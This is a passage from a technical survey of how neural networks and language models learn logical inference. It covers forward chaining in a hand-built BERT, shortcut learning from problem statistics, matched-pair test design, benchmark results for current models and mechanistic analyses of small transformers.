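In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on Hänni and colleagues' task of computing every pairwise AND, and the networks learned an even less localised solution. His standard set-up had 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 hidden neurons. Every neuron in the trained networks received every input, with a weight close to one of two values, and contributed to every output, whereas most weights in Hänni and colleagues' design are zero.

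Typical weights were 0.1 and −0.25. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups, according to which weight each input has. Newgas illustrates the mechanism with a constant of 0.05 added before the ReLU, leaving out the noise from other inputs:

| Group | Weights on x and y | Both off | Only y on | Only x on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
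| Q | 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| R | −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(P + S − Q − R) | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

None of the four groups computes AND, but the combination in the last row does. Newgas points out that other combinations of the same groups give other truth tables. For instance, (Q + R − 2S)/0.15 is exclusive "or". The connective the network computes therefore depends on the next layer's weights as well as on the hidden neurons.

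The solution also depends on the inputs being sparse. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were on at once, the networks began to learn cruder solutions instead, particularly when they had no more hidden neurons than inputs. In one of these solutions, the output was roughly 0.4 times the sum of x and y, which is highest when both are on but does not compute AND.

A gate in a trained network can therefore be spread across several neurons. Ablating neuron 4 in the 16-neuron network would weaken four AND gates but might not destroy any of them. An analyst who tested neurons one at a time could wrongly conclude that the network contained no AND gates. To find them, the analyst has to examine groups of neurons together with the weights applied to their outputs.

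### A transformer built to run forward chaining

In all these networks, the weights determine which features are combined. A network with a gate for "$x_3$ and $x_6$" cannot use a new rule about $x_3$ and $x_7$ unless its weights change. A language model that solves logic problems has to apply new rules given in the prompt, so it needs a mechanism that takes the rule as an input.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, chose weights that make BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, run forward chaining. Unlike the models described earlier, BERT lets each position attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Each problem consists of facts, Horn rules with one to three conditions, and a query, all in a fixed template. The statements have the form "Alice is happy", with adjectives from a list of 150.

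The first layer parses each rule into one vector with four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a vector that identifies an adjective, called its signature, and a number for the adjective's truth value. Signatures are random unit vectors, chosen so that the dot product of any two different ones is below 0.5. A rule with fewer than three conditions is padded with conditions that always count as true. A fact A becomes the rule "true implies A", and a query Q becomes "Q implies Q".

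**Broadcasting.** In the next layer, three attention heads fetch truth values, one head for each condition slot. For a condition A, the query vector contains A's signature and the number 1/4. The key at another rule contains the signature and truth value of that rule's conclusion, both multiplied by a large constant β. The dot products are:

| Conclusion of the other rule | Score |
|---|---|
| A, already established | 5β/4 |
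| A, not yet established | β |
| A different statement | less than 3β/4 |

With β large enough, the softmax puts nearly all the attention on the highest score. The head then copies a value close to 1 into the condition slot if any rule or fact has established A, and a value close to 0 if A appears only as an unestablished conclusion.

If no rule concluded A, the head would have to attend to some other statement, which might be true. The parsing layer prevents this by adding a dummy rule "false implies A" for every condition. Its score of β is higher than that of any different statement, and its truth value is 0.

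**Firing the rule.** The MLP layer then works on each rule separately. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the three values that the heads fetched, it sets the truth value of the conclusion to

$$10\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2.3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2.4)].$$

The attention heads give each true condition a value of at least 0.8 and each false one a value of at most 0.2. If all three conditions are true, the values add up to at least 2.4, and the MLP layer outputs exactly 1. If one is false, the sum is at most 2.2, and the layer outputs exactly 0. The MLP layer therefore acts as an AND gate, and its exact outputs keep the small errors left by attention from building up from one round to the next.

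**Repeating.** Every later layer has the same weights and performs another round. In the earlier example, the facts are A and B, the rules are "A and B imply C" and "C implies D", and the query is D. After parsing, the second layer finds A and B among the facts and sets C to 1. It leaves D at 0 because C was still 0 when the heads fetched its value. The third layer fetches the new value of C and sets D to 1. The fourth layer copies the value of D into "D implies D", from which the model reads its answer.

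Parsing and reading out take two layers, so a model with $n$ layers can handle problems of logical depth up to $n-2$. Zhang and colleagues implemented the construction in the twelve-layer version of BERT, and it solved every problem up to depth 10.

This model has tacit knowledge of modus ponens in Davies's sense, at least for its 150 adjectives and its fixed template, because the same heads and MLP weights apply every rule, whatever it is about. Truth values pass only from a rule's conditions to its conclusion, so given B and "if A then B", the model does not set A to 1.

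The model also shows how a test of chaining could go wrong. Suppose an experimenter sets C to 0 after the second layer. In a four-layer model, D does not become true in time and the answer changes. In the twelve-layer model, the third layer derives C again from A and B, so D becomes true one round late and the final answer stays the same. The experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model does not need C to reach D. To show that it does, the experimenter would have to hold C at 0 in every layer.

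### Why depth limits inference

A twelve-layer model of this kind cannot solve a problem that needs eleven rounds. A better-designed construction might handle more rounds, but complexity theory gives strong reason to think that no fixed number of layers is enough for all Horn problems.

An ordinary computer can decide what follows from a set of Horn rules in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, which places Horn inference in the class P. Horn inference is also P-complete, meaning that a simple procedure can translate any other problem in P into a set of Horn rules. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that circuits of threshold gates with a fixed number of layers can simulate a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision. If such a transformer could solve every Horn problem, these circuits could solve every problem in P. Most computer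 scientists believe that they cannot, although nobody has proved it. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, therefore state that transformers of bounded depth cannot solve Horn problems perfectly under standard assumptions.

Despite the limit, a network can sometimes reach a conclusion in fewer layers than forward chaining takes rounds. Suppose each rule has one condition and each letter is the condition of at most one rule, as in "A implies B", "B implies C", "C implies D" and "D implies E". One layer can combine neighbouring rules into "A implies C" and "C implies E", and the next can combine those into "A implies E". Each layer doubles the number of original rules that a combined rule covers, so ten layers can cover a chain of 1,024 rules. Such a network would reach E by valid steps without first marking B, C and D as true,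 so an analyst who searched only for forward chaining would miss it. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rules with several conditions in general, and the P-completeness of Horn inference makes one unlikely.

Writing down intermediate steps relaxes the limit, because each conclusion becomes part of the input and the same layers can run again on it. A problem with N letters has at most N conclusions to add, so a model that writes one new conclusion per line can finish forward chaining in at most N lines, however deep the problem is. Each line needs only enough layers to find a rule whose conditions already appear in the text.

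### From existence to training

Zhang and colleagues prove only that suitable weights exist. Training starts from random weights and may never reach the hand-chosen ones, or it may stop at others that give the right answers on the training examples. Vompa and Tammet cite theoretical work according to which gradient descent would need exponentially many steps to directly learn functions that require serial computation, although transformers can learn them efficiently from examples with written intermediate steps.

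Even in very small networks, the mechanism that training finds can depend on how the designers measure error. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) recounts a dispute over a network trained to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 hidden neurons. Critics argued that the network mostly exploited a term in the set-up that mixed its inputs, and did not really compute more functions than it had neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a version to minimise the fourth power of the errors instead of the square, which penalises large errors more heavily. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), they argue that this version does compute in superposition, with each function spread over its own small set of neurons. Replacing the learned sets with hand-designed ones raised the loss by only 10 to 20%.

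Zhang and colleagues also trained BERT on the forward-chaining problems that their hand-built version solves, which allows a direct comparison. The trained model was almost perfect on problems like those in its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on problems generated in a different way.

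## Whether accuracy survives a change in the statistics of the problems

Two years before BERT's failure, a similar experiment seemed to show that transformers can learn to reason from rules. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to judge whether statements follow from small sets of facts and rules in simple English. Any statement that did not follow counted as false. In one example, Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green. Working out whether Bob is green takes two rounds of forward chaining.

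A model trained only on problems up to depth 3 scored 98.8% at depth 4 and 97.6% at depth 5. Clark and colleagues concluded that transformers can act as limited "soft theorem provers". But the result depended on the depth of the training problems. A model trained up to depth 2 scored 71.1% at depth 3 and 37.2% at depth 5. One trained only at depth 0 scored 11.2% at depth 5, far below the 50% expected from guessing. In its training data, a positive statement was true only if it appeared in the text, so the model probably learned to look statements up and therefore rejected conclusions that needed a rule.

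Clark and colleagues left open whether their models were reasoning. They claimed only that the models gave the same outputs as a formal reasoner for the same inputs, which in Davies's terms is a claim of conformity. Even this weaker claim was uncertain, because the same kind of random generator produced both the training and test problems.

### Two generators for one set of problems

Zhang and colleagues used two problem generators to test conformity. The problems contain 5 to 30 statements, up to four times as many rules, and a logical depth of at most 6. Over 99.99% of all such problems have 30 statements and 120 rules, so drawing evenly from them would almost never produce a smaller one. Each generator therefore chooses a size first.

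The Rule-Priority generator (RP) picks facts, rules and a query at random, and runs forward chaining to find out whether the query follows. The Label-Priority generator (LP) first arranges the statements in levels and marks each one true or false, then draws rules that fit the marks, so that true conditions never lead to a false conclusion. The true statements in the lowest level become the facts. Both generators use the same vocabulary and sentence template, and either could produce any problem in the set.

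Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on 560,000 problems from each generator, minus those they held out for testing. They also trained it on a mixture of the two and tested it on LP*, a variant of LP whose conclusions tend to have more alternative proofs. The table shows percentage accuracy at each logical depth.

| Depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained on both, tested on both | Trained on both, tested on LP* |
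|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

A model that ran forward chaining would do well on problems from every generator, because whether a query follows depends only on the facts and rules in the problem. Lack of capacity does not explain why the trained BERT failed to generalise, since the hand-built BERT solves every one of these problems. Zhang and colleagues call it a paradox that BERT could reach near-perfect accuracy and still fail to generalise, and they conclude that it had not learned to reason.

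The failure rules out a general implementation of forward chaining, but not a partial one. The RP-trained model still scored 96.0% on LP problems of depth 3, so it may have chained correctly for a few rounds and guessed after that. The LP-trained model looks worse, scoring only 66.9% on RP problems of depth 1, where a provable query needs a single use of a rule, and slightly higher at depth 6. A model whose only limitation was too few layers would do better at depth 1 than at depth 6.

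A model can be almost perfect on problems from one generator and poor on problems from another if its errors are concentrated in problems that the first rarely produces. Suppose some kind of problem makes up 0.5% of one sample and 50% of another, and the model gets half of these problems wrong. These errors lower its accuracy by 0.25 percentage points on the first sample and 25 points on the second. High accuracy on a random sample is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on problems that are rare in that sample, even if the generator could produce all of them.

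### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

BERT could do well without forward chaining because simple counts, such as the number of rules, help predict the answer. If the statements and facts stay fixed, adding a rule preserves every existing conclusion and may allow new ones, so the chance that a random query follows can only stay the same or rise. The query was provable in about half of the RP problems with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80.

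The number of conditions per rule matters too, because a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one. Zhang and colleagues argue that such statistical features are inherent in logical problems, not a result of careless data collection. Their argument assumes that everything else stays fixed, so a generator could still hide or reverse these features. In Vompa and Tammet's version of the LP data, which they balanced by depth, problems with more facts were slightly less likely to have a provable query.

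Their measurements also help explain why a model trained on one generator fails on the other. The number of rules that conclude the query correlated with provability at 0.486 in their RP data, but at only 0.090 in their LP data. LP gives a rule to every statement above the lowest level, whether true or false, so having a rule is weak evidence that a statement follows. The correlation between provability and the ratio of rules to facts changed sign, from −0.139 in RP to 0.437 in LP, so a model that relied on this ratio in one sample would make errors in the other.

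To test whether BERT used the number of rules as a shortcut, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced RP set. For each number of rules up to 80, half the queries were provable, and the number of problems of each size stayed about the same. At depth 6, the model trained on ordinary RP scored 95.5% on ordinary problems and 88.3% on balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues say that only the use of this shortcut can explain the drop, but some of it may come from balanced problems being harder, because a model trained on the balanced set also scored lower on them (94.4%) than on ordinary ones (97.0%). Training on balanced problems also raised accuracy on LP at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, so removing the shortcut did help the model generalise.

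Removing many features this way soon becomes impractical. If a share $p$ of the problems with some feature are provable, then balancing them without reducing their number requires a starting sample at least

$$\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as large, because the unprovable ones have to fill half the places. Among RP problems with 15 facts, 90.8% were provable, which requires about 5.5 times as many. Adding a narrow range for the average rule length raised the share to 97.5% and the requirement to 20 times. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raised them to 99.1% and about 56 times. And someone first has to think of the features, including combinations that nobody would guess.

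### Matched pairs

Vompa and Tammet used what they call the r2 heuristic, which gives each problem a near-copy with the opposite answer instead of throwing problems away. In the following example pair, the query is D in both problems.

| | D follows | D does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | A, B | A, B |
| Rules in both | A and B imply C; C implies F; E implies F | A and B imply C; C implies F; E implies F |
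| Changed rule | C implies D | E implies D |

The first round of forward chaining adds C in both problems. The second adds F and D in the left-hand problem but only F in the right-hand one, where D is never added because E is never added. Both problems have two facts, four rules, five conditions and the same six letters. In each, D appears once in the rules, as a conclusion, and forward chaining runs for two rounds. Any procedure that uses only these counts must give both problems the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right.

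Most of Vompa and Tammet's pairs differ slightly in their counts. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies the list of counts $\phi$ by weights $w$. To separate two problems by a margin $\epsilon$, it needs

$$\lVert w \rVert \geq \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert \phi_1 - \phi_2 \rVert}.$$

The closer the counts, the larger the weights must be to separate them. Training usually penalises large weights, which discourages the counting shortcut. In the pair above the counts are equal, so no weights would be large enough.

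A network could still solve that pair without chaining. It could find the rule that ends in D and check whether that rule's condition is the conclusion of another rule, which is true of C but not of E. Adding "G implies E" to both problems defeats this check, because E is then a conclusion too, but checking one step further back would work again. A pair therefore excludes only the shortcuts that give both problems the same answer. As the pairs get harder, the shortcuts that still work get closer to real inference.

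Tests also need edits that change counts, such as the number of rules, without changing the answer. An example in *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) starts from the fact that Anne is green or blue. The rules are that green people are cold, blue people are cold, cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are nice, so it follows that Anne is nice. Merging the first two rules into "green or blue people are cold" reduces the number of rules by one, and it still follows that Anne is nice. Deleting "young people are nice" also reduces the number by one, but then the conclusion no longer follows.

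Random problems often contain several proofs of the query, so Vompa and Tammet usually had to change more than one rule to make a provable RP query unprovable. When they removed a rule, they tried to replace it with one that had the same conclusion but conditions that did not hold. This table gives the correlation of three counts with provability in their RP data:

| Count | Original problems | Altered copies | Both together |
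|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Occurrences of the query | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |

The correlations fall because the copies reverse them. Vompa and Tammet warn that a network might learn to tell originals from copies and use the same count in opposite ways for the two groups.

Vompa and Tammet also removed a shortcut created by how Zhang and colleagues measured depth. For an unprovable query, Zhang and colleagues used the depth at which a backward search from the query fails. Forward chaining often runs out of new conclusions after only a few rounds on such problems, so problems where it ran longer were more likely to be provable. Vompa and Tammet instead balanced unprovable problems by the number of rounds until forward chaining adds nothing new.

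### Learning to answer without writing the steps

Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers from scratch on RP problems with up to 30 letters and depth 6, and tested them on LP. The inputs marked each letter as a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the query, so the networks did not have to work out the grammar of a rule. The standard version had eight layers.

Besides the matched pairs, they made two changes to training. The first was to let every position in the problem attend to every other. Suppose "if B then C" comes before "if A then B", and A is a fact. In an ordinary language model, the position of C in the earlier rule cannot use the later rule, so the model cannot mark C as proved there, but it can when positions also attend to later ones.

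The other change was joint training on two targets for each problem, a direct answer and a written-out forward-chaining solution. The network could not see one while producing the other, so it could not copy the answer from the written steps. But the same weights had to produce both, which encouraged the network to follow the same steps when it answered directly.

Direct answers were right on 56.8% of LP problems up to depth 6 with none of these changes, and on 85.7% with all three. Averaged over matching versions of the network, joint training added 18.9 percentage points and two-way visibility added 8.4. Matched pairs added 7.1 points in networks with joint training but made almost no difference in those without it. With equal numbers of training problems, the pairs still raised average accuracy over three runs from 76.9% to 85.1%, so their benefit did not come merely from having more data.

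On the RP problems themselves, matched pairs without joint training greatly reduced accuracy. The plainest network's direct accuracy fell from 87.9% to 55.7%. Vompa and Tammet attribute the drop to the network's reliance on the counts. Once the pairs made the counts useless, they argue, the network learned nothing to replace them.

They then added layers to the version with all three changes. Accuracy on LP problems with up to 30 letters, in per cent, was:

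| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Written out, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Written out, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 96 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 77.8 | 96.0 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

Networks with 48 or more layers were nearly as accurate when they answered directly as when they wrote out their reasoning, with a gap of at most one point at every reasoning depth up to 6. They had never trained on LP problems, so this is a large improvement on Zhang and colleagues' result. Adding attention heads did not have the same effect, and adding layers helped only with joint training. A 32-layer network trained without it scored 61.6% on LP.

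On LP problems deeper than those in training, even the 128-layer network did better when it wrote out its steps. When the problems also had up to 60 letters, it scored 83.0% with written steps and 78.0% directly at depths 7 to 12. But on equally large and deep problems from RP, the training generator, it scored 81.0% with written steps and 88.9% directly. A long written solution gives the network many chances to make a mistake.

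### What perfect accuracy leaves open

A network that scores 100.0% on LP may still make rare errors, because the test is finite. Vompa and Tammet used 500 problems for each combination of depth and answer, or 7,000 up to depth 6. If a network gets all 7,000 right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such problems is below about 0.04%. But a different generator might produce far more of the problems that the network gets wrong.

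Testing every possible problem would not identify a network's mechanism either. The table network and the matching network gave the same answers to all 16,900 of their prompts. A network might also use any of several valid procedures, such as chaining forward from the facts, searching backward from the query, or combining neighbouring rules into longer ones, and all three would give the right answer.

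Vompa and Tammet looked for traces of these procedures with a probe that needs no training. The network's output weights distinguish "provable" from "unprovable" at the last layer. For each earlier layer, they calculated the rotation that best aligns its activations with those of the last layer, then applied the output weights to the rotated activations. This gave the answer each position would produce at each layer.

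In the eight-layer network, how soon the correct answer appeared at the query depended on the number of conditions per rule. With one condition, the answer settled after about $\log_2 \delta$ layers, where $\delta$ is the logical depth, so about three layers for depth 6. A network could reach the answer that quickly by combining rules. With three conditions, the answer took about as many layers as the logical depth, as it would with forward chaining. The same network may therefore use different procedures for different problems.

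In deeper networks, the probe was better able to tell from the problem text which intermediate letters followed. This suggests forward chaining, because combining rules would not mark the intermediate letters as true. But forward chaining should need only about six layers for depth 6, and the networks needed 48 to match written reasoning on LP. Vompa and Tammet cannot fully explain the difference, and suggest that the networks do something between the two procedures. They did not test whether altering the activations changed the answer.

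Vompa and Tammet found another sign of mixed methods in a single-layer network that they ran eight times in a row. With the same weights, its answer settled only after about six or more passes on LP problems of depth 6, but earlier on RP problems of the same depth. They interpret this as a shortcut that survived on familiar problems, though combining rules could also produce an early answer.

### Current language models

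Written reasoning makes a similar difference to large language models, which were not trained mainly on one artificial generator. Vompa and Tammet gave their problems to open models with about 30 billion weights. When the models had to answer directly, their accuracy on LP fell to about 50% from depth 2 onwards. Alibaba's Qwen 3 stayed above 90% on both generators up to depth 6 when it could write out its steps.

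*PrologMCP* (2026) compares language models on 400 problems from PARARULE-Plus, a collection of rule-based questions in ordinary language. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored below 80% at every depth and did worst at depth 1, so chain length cannot have been its only difficulty. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 99.8%, but it is a different model, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a cleaner comparison because it ran in both standard and reasoning modes. Its accuracy declined with depth in standard mode but held up in reasoning mode.

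With scores this high, many older tests no longer distinguish the best models. *HyperLogic* (2026) reports that three frontier models scored within three points of one another on five of seven existing tests. On the paper's own Chinese-language benchmark, which is harder, seven models scored between 44.6% and 77.6%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, reached its limit of 131,000 tokens without a usable answer in 99 of 585 attempts.

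Changing a rule can also make a strong model fail on more practical problems. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance, generated from 120 rules. Its designers inverted the comparisons in each rule's conditions, turning "greater than" into "less than", and added the option "None of the above", which was now correct. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the new answer 21% of the time. It failed to follow the inverted rule and chose the old answer 63% of the time, perhaps because the rule's wording was familiar or because what the model had learned about machines made the old repair plausible.

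The deepest test so far uses Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) generated programs with logical depths from 0 to 22. Only one rule led to each conclusion, so a solver never had to choose between proofs. Every program came with one provable query and one unprovable query, each about different objects. The facts for the unprovable query were copies of those for the provable one, with a single error. Both queries shared the same program text, so counting its rules or facts could not tell them apart.

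Eight models that reason before answering were almost perfect on shallow problems, but beyond depth 10 most approached 50%, the accuracy of guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 matched it up to depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22. Both companies have since released newer models. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves the largest of these problems in half a second.

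Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not learned a robust, general procedure for such proofs. But the deeper programs were also much longer, with a median of 62,000 tokens at depth 22 compared with 133 at depth 0. To separate the effects of depth and length, the researchers asked four open models questions of different depths about the same texts, which had a median length of about 2,600 tokens. Average accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10, so depth mattered. But depth-0 questions only require finding a fact, and the same models had answered 99.1% of them correctly on short programs, so length alone lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. A model that can apply a rule correctly may still fail on a long program because it doesn't find the premises. The output limit, 64,000 tokens for most models, may also have lowered some scores.

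Many of the models answered "unprovable" more often as the problems got deeper. Always giving that answer scores 50% on a balanced test without proving anything. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries, claiming that conditions were missing when the program contained them. It correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable ones, but only 11% of its explanations for these mentioned the missing fact.

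GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable queries at the same depth. Its reasoning summary identified the missing fact in 34 cases, and in 21 it wrongly identified other, provable facts as missing. The rest gave a vague explanation or none. OpenAI publishes only summaries of the model's reasoning, so some of these may have left out a correct step. The 21 wrong explanations are harder to explain this way, because a model that had followed the proof would have derived those facts.

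## Small transformers trained on logic and taken apart

Even a perfect score doesn't show how a network reached its answers, and a model with billions of weights is hard to trace from input to output. Several groups have therefore trained very small transformers on only inference problems and tried to work out what the networks learned. Their conclusions conflict, with some describing a network that applies one rule after another and others a network that learned to answer without doing so.

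### One written step at a time

In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) trained a transformer with 144,384 weights, two layers with one attention head each, and no MLP layers. The task is to determine whether a sixth rule follows from five given rules, each with one condition. In the prompt `C>D,A>B,B>C,E>F,D>E|A>F`, the five given rules come before the bar and the sixth, "if A then F", comes after it. The sixth rule follows because assuming A and applying modus ponens five times gives F.

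The network has to write out the chain before its answer, so the correct output is `A>B,B>C,C>D,D>E,E>F-1`, where 1 means yes. If the chain breaks off early, the network fills the remaining places with blanks and ends with 0. It learned from 3,072 of about 469 billion possible problems and then solved nearly all the held-out test problems.

The head in the second layer works as an induction head. Researchers first described induction heads in transformers trained on ordinary text, where these heads continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. If "New York" appears early in a text and the latest word is "New", an induction head finds the earlier "New" and raises the score of "York". This takes two layers, because the position of "York" at first contains no information about the word before it.

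Suppose the network has just written `A>` and must complete the rule. The first layer copies the condition of every rule in the prompt two places forward, onto the conclusion. It also copies the A that the network has just written one place forward, onto the `>`. The relevant positions then hold the following letters:

| Position | Its own token | Letter copied there by the first layer |
|---|---|---|
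| End of `C>D` | D | C |
| End of `A>B` | B | A |
| End of `B>C` | C | B |
| End of `E>F` | F | E |
| End of `D>E` | E | D |
| The `>` just written | > | A |

In the second layer, the query at the last `>` contains the copied A. It matches the key at the end of `A>B`, where the first layer also put an A. The head's value at that position contains B, so the network outputs B.

After the comma that follows, the network has to choose the next rule. The first layer copies B onto the comma, and the second layer finds a rule that begins with B, `B>C`, and copies its first letter. The network therefore writes B again and can then complete the new rule. At the end, the network copies F from the question to the last position and checks whether F is among the conclusions it has written.

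On 4,096 new problems, the second-layer head placed on average 99.2% of its attention on the expected letter when completing a rule and 99.8% when choosing the next one. Maltoni and Ferrara also translated the head's queries, keys and values back into letters, and the expected letter almost always ranked first. They did not ablate or patch anything, but the network has so few parts that there are hardly any other explanations. Information can move between positions only through two heads, and if one of them puts 99% of its attention on a single letter, nearly everything it delivers comes from that letter. The evidence for the final check is weaker because it rests on fainter links, found by averaging over many problems.

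The order of learning also suggests that the network's verdict depends on the chain. In one training run, the network wrote complete chains correctly by the fiftieth pass through the data, but its final digit was right only 54.7% of the time. The circuit for the verdict formed later. But only about a fifth of the runs succeeded within 250 passes, and the analysis covers only successful runs.

### Several steps before the first word

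A network that writes down every conclusion can use the same two layers for each step. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a task that requires several internal steps before the network can write anything. The prompt lists the 15 links of a tree with 16 numbered nodes, then names a goal at the end of a branch, followed by the root. The network must write the path from root to goal. If each link "4→8" stands for the rule "if 4 then 8", the path is a proof of the goal from the root.

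Maltoni and Ferrara give an example with root 4 and goal 9. The links include 4→8, 4→13, 8→2, 8→11, 2→5 and 5→9. Two links lead away from the root, and nothing at the root shows whether 8 or 13 leads to the goal. Going backward from the goal requires no choice, because only one link leads to each node.

Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer has six layers with one head each, and 1.2 million weights. Its first layer copies the start of each link onto the end of the link, much as in the two-layer network, and copies the goal to the last position of the prompt. The later heads then climb the tree, one link per layer:

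| Layer | Link the head finds | Node added at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (copies the goal) | 9 |
| 2 | 5→9 | 5 |
| 3 | 2→5 | 2 |
| 4 | 8→2 | 8 |
| 5 | 4→8 | 4 |

The search has reached the root through 8, so the network writes 8. It then repeats the search from its new position to find the next node.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a form of patching in which the analyst swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right. If the head in layer 3 contributes only the node two links above the goal, its output should be the same for any two trees that share that node. They replaced each head's output with its output on another tree that shared the node the head was supposed to contribute, and the network kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five links. Swapping the output of an unused head would also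 do no harm, but the heads cannot all be unused, because information about the tree reaches the last position only through them.

Five layers of climbing cover five links, but some paths have as many as 15. For longer paths, the network also searches from other nodes in parallel and stores the partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. If the last position holds the path from B to the goal and a register token holds the path from A to B, the final layers can join them. Patching the register tokens made no difference on paths of up to four links, almost no difference on paths of five, and a large difference on longer ones. How the network joins the partial paths is still unclear.

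The last two layers also raise the scores of the current node's children, except for those at the end of a branch. When the goal is more than one link away, ruling out these dead ends is valid reasoning, but choosing among the remaining children this way is a guess. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the network deduces up to a certain depth and relies on simple heuristics beyond it.

They report an accuracy of 99.7% on unseen trees. Maltoni and Ferrara found that the published code scored single nodes rather than whole paths, and that the data contained a clue, because a child off the correct path always had a higher number than its parent. They corrected both problems and still obtained 99.9%, with the same backward search. Their two-layer network reached only 54% on this task. When they let it write the path from the goal up to the root, it reached 99.7% after just two passes through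 the data.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a one-layer network can learn to solve the same kind of task by first writing the path from goal to root and then reversing it. Writing this longer answer lets the network do without extra layers.

### When the answer is only yes or no

Networks trained without written steps do much worse. Maltoni and Ferrara trained a six-layer version with eight heads per layer to give only the final 1 or 0 for their five-rule problems. With 150,000 training problems, it memorised the answers and did little better than guessing on new problems.

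An earlier version of their data had seemed to give a better result, since a small network solved the problems without written steps. But the network contained no induction heads. The unprovable problems in that version always included one more letter than the provable ones, and the network had learned to count the different letters.

Pirozelli and Cozman (2025), in *A Study of Modus Ponens in Transformer Models*, had more success with yes-or-no answers, though on shorter problems. They trained BERT-style networks on 900,000 problems, each with a starting letter, six rules and a final letter. A problem counts as true if the starting letter allows two uses of modus ponens and two rules in a row lead to the final letter. It counts as false if there is only one rule at each end. Two of their examples are:

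| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Starting letter | r | m |
| Rules in the order given | f→m, r→t, m→p, a→y, t→w, y→b | w→o, m→y, s→j, k→q, o→g, g→s |
| Final letter | p | q |
| Chain from the start | r→t→w | m→y |
| Chain to the final letter | f→m→p | k→q |
| Left over | a→y→b | w→o→g→s→j |

A single-layer network needed 48 attention heads to exceed 99% accuracy. Among networks with two to six layers and at most six heads per layer, 97% reached that level. But on problems with three steps at each end, networks that were nearly perfect on their training data failed on new problems, even after up to 10,000 passes. Pirozelli and Cozman also trained five networks only on problems without the letter p, and the best scored 93% on problems with it.

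Pirozelli and Cozman conclude that the networks do not make inferential steps. They hypothesise that the networks use a shortcut with two parts, matching and aggregation. In matching, attention heads detect individual rules, such as "r→t" and "t→w". In aggregation, the MLP layers check whether the detected rules form a chain, which they can do only if they have memorised which combinations of rules form one. Pirozelli and Cozman estimate that there are at least 422,500 combinations to learn for two-step problems and about 274 million for three-step problems, which would explain why the networks failed on the latter.

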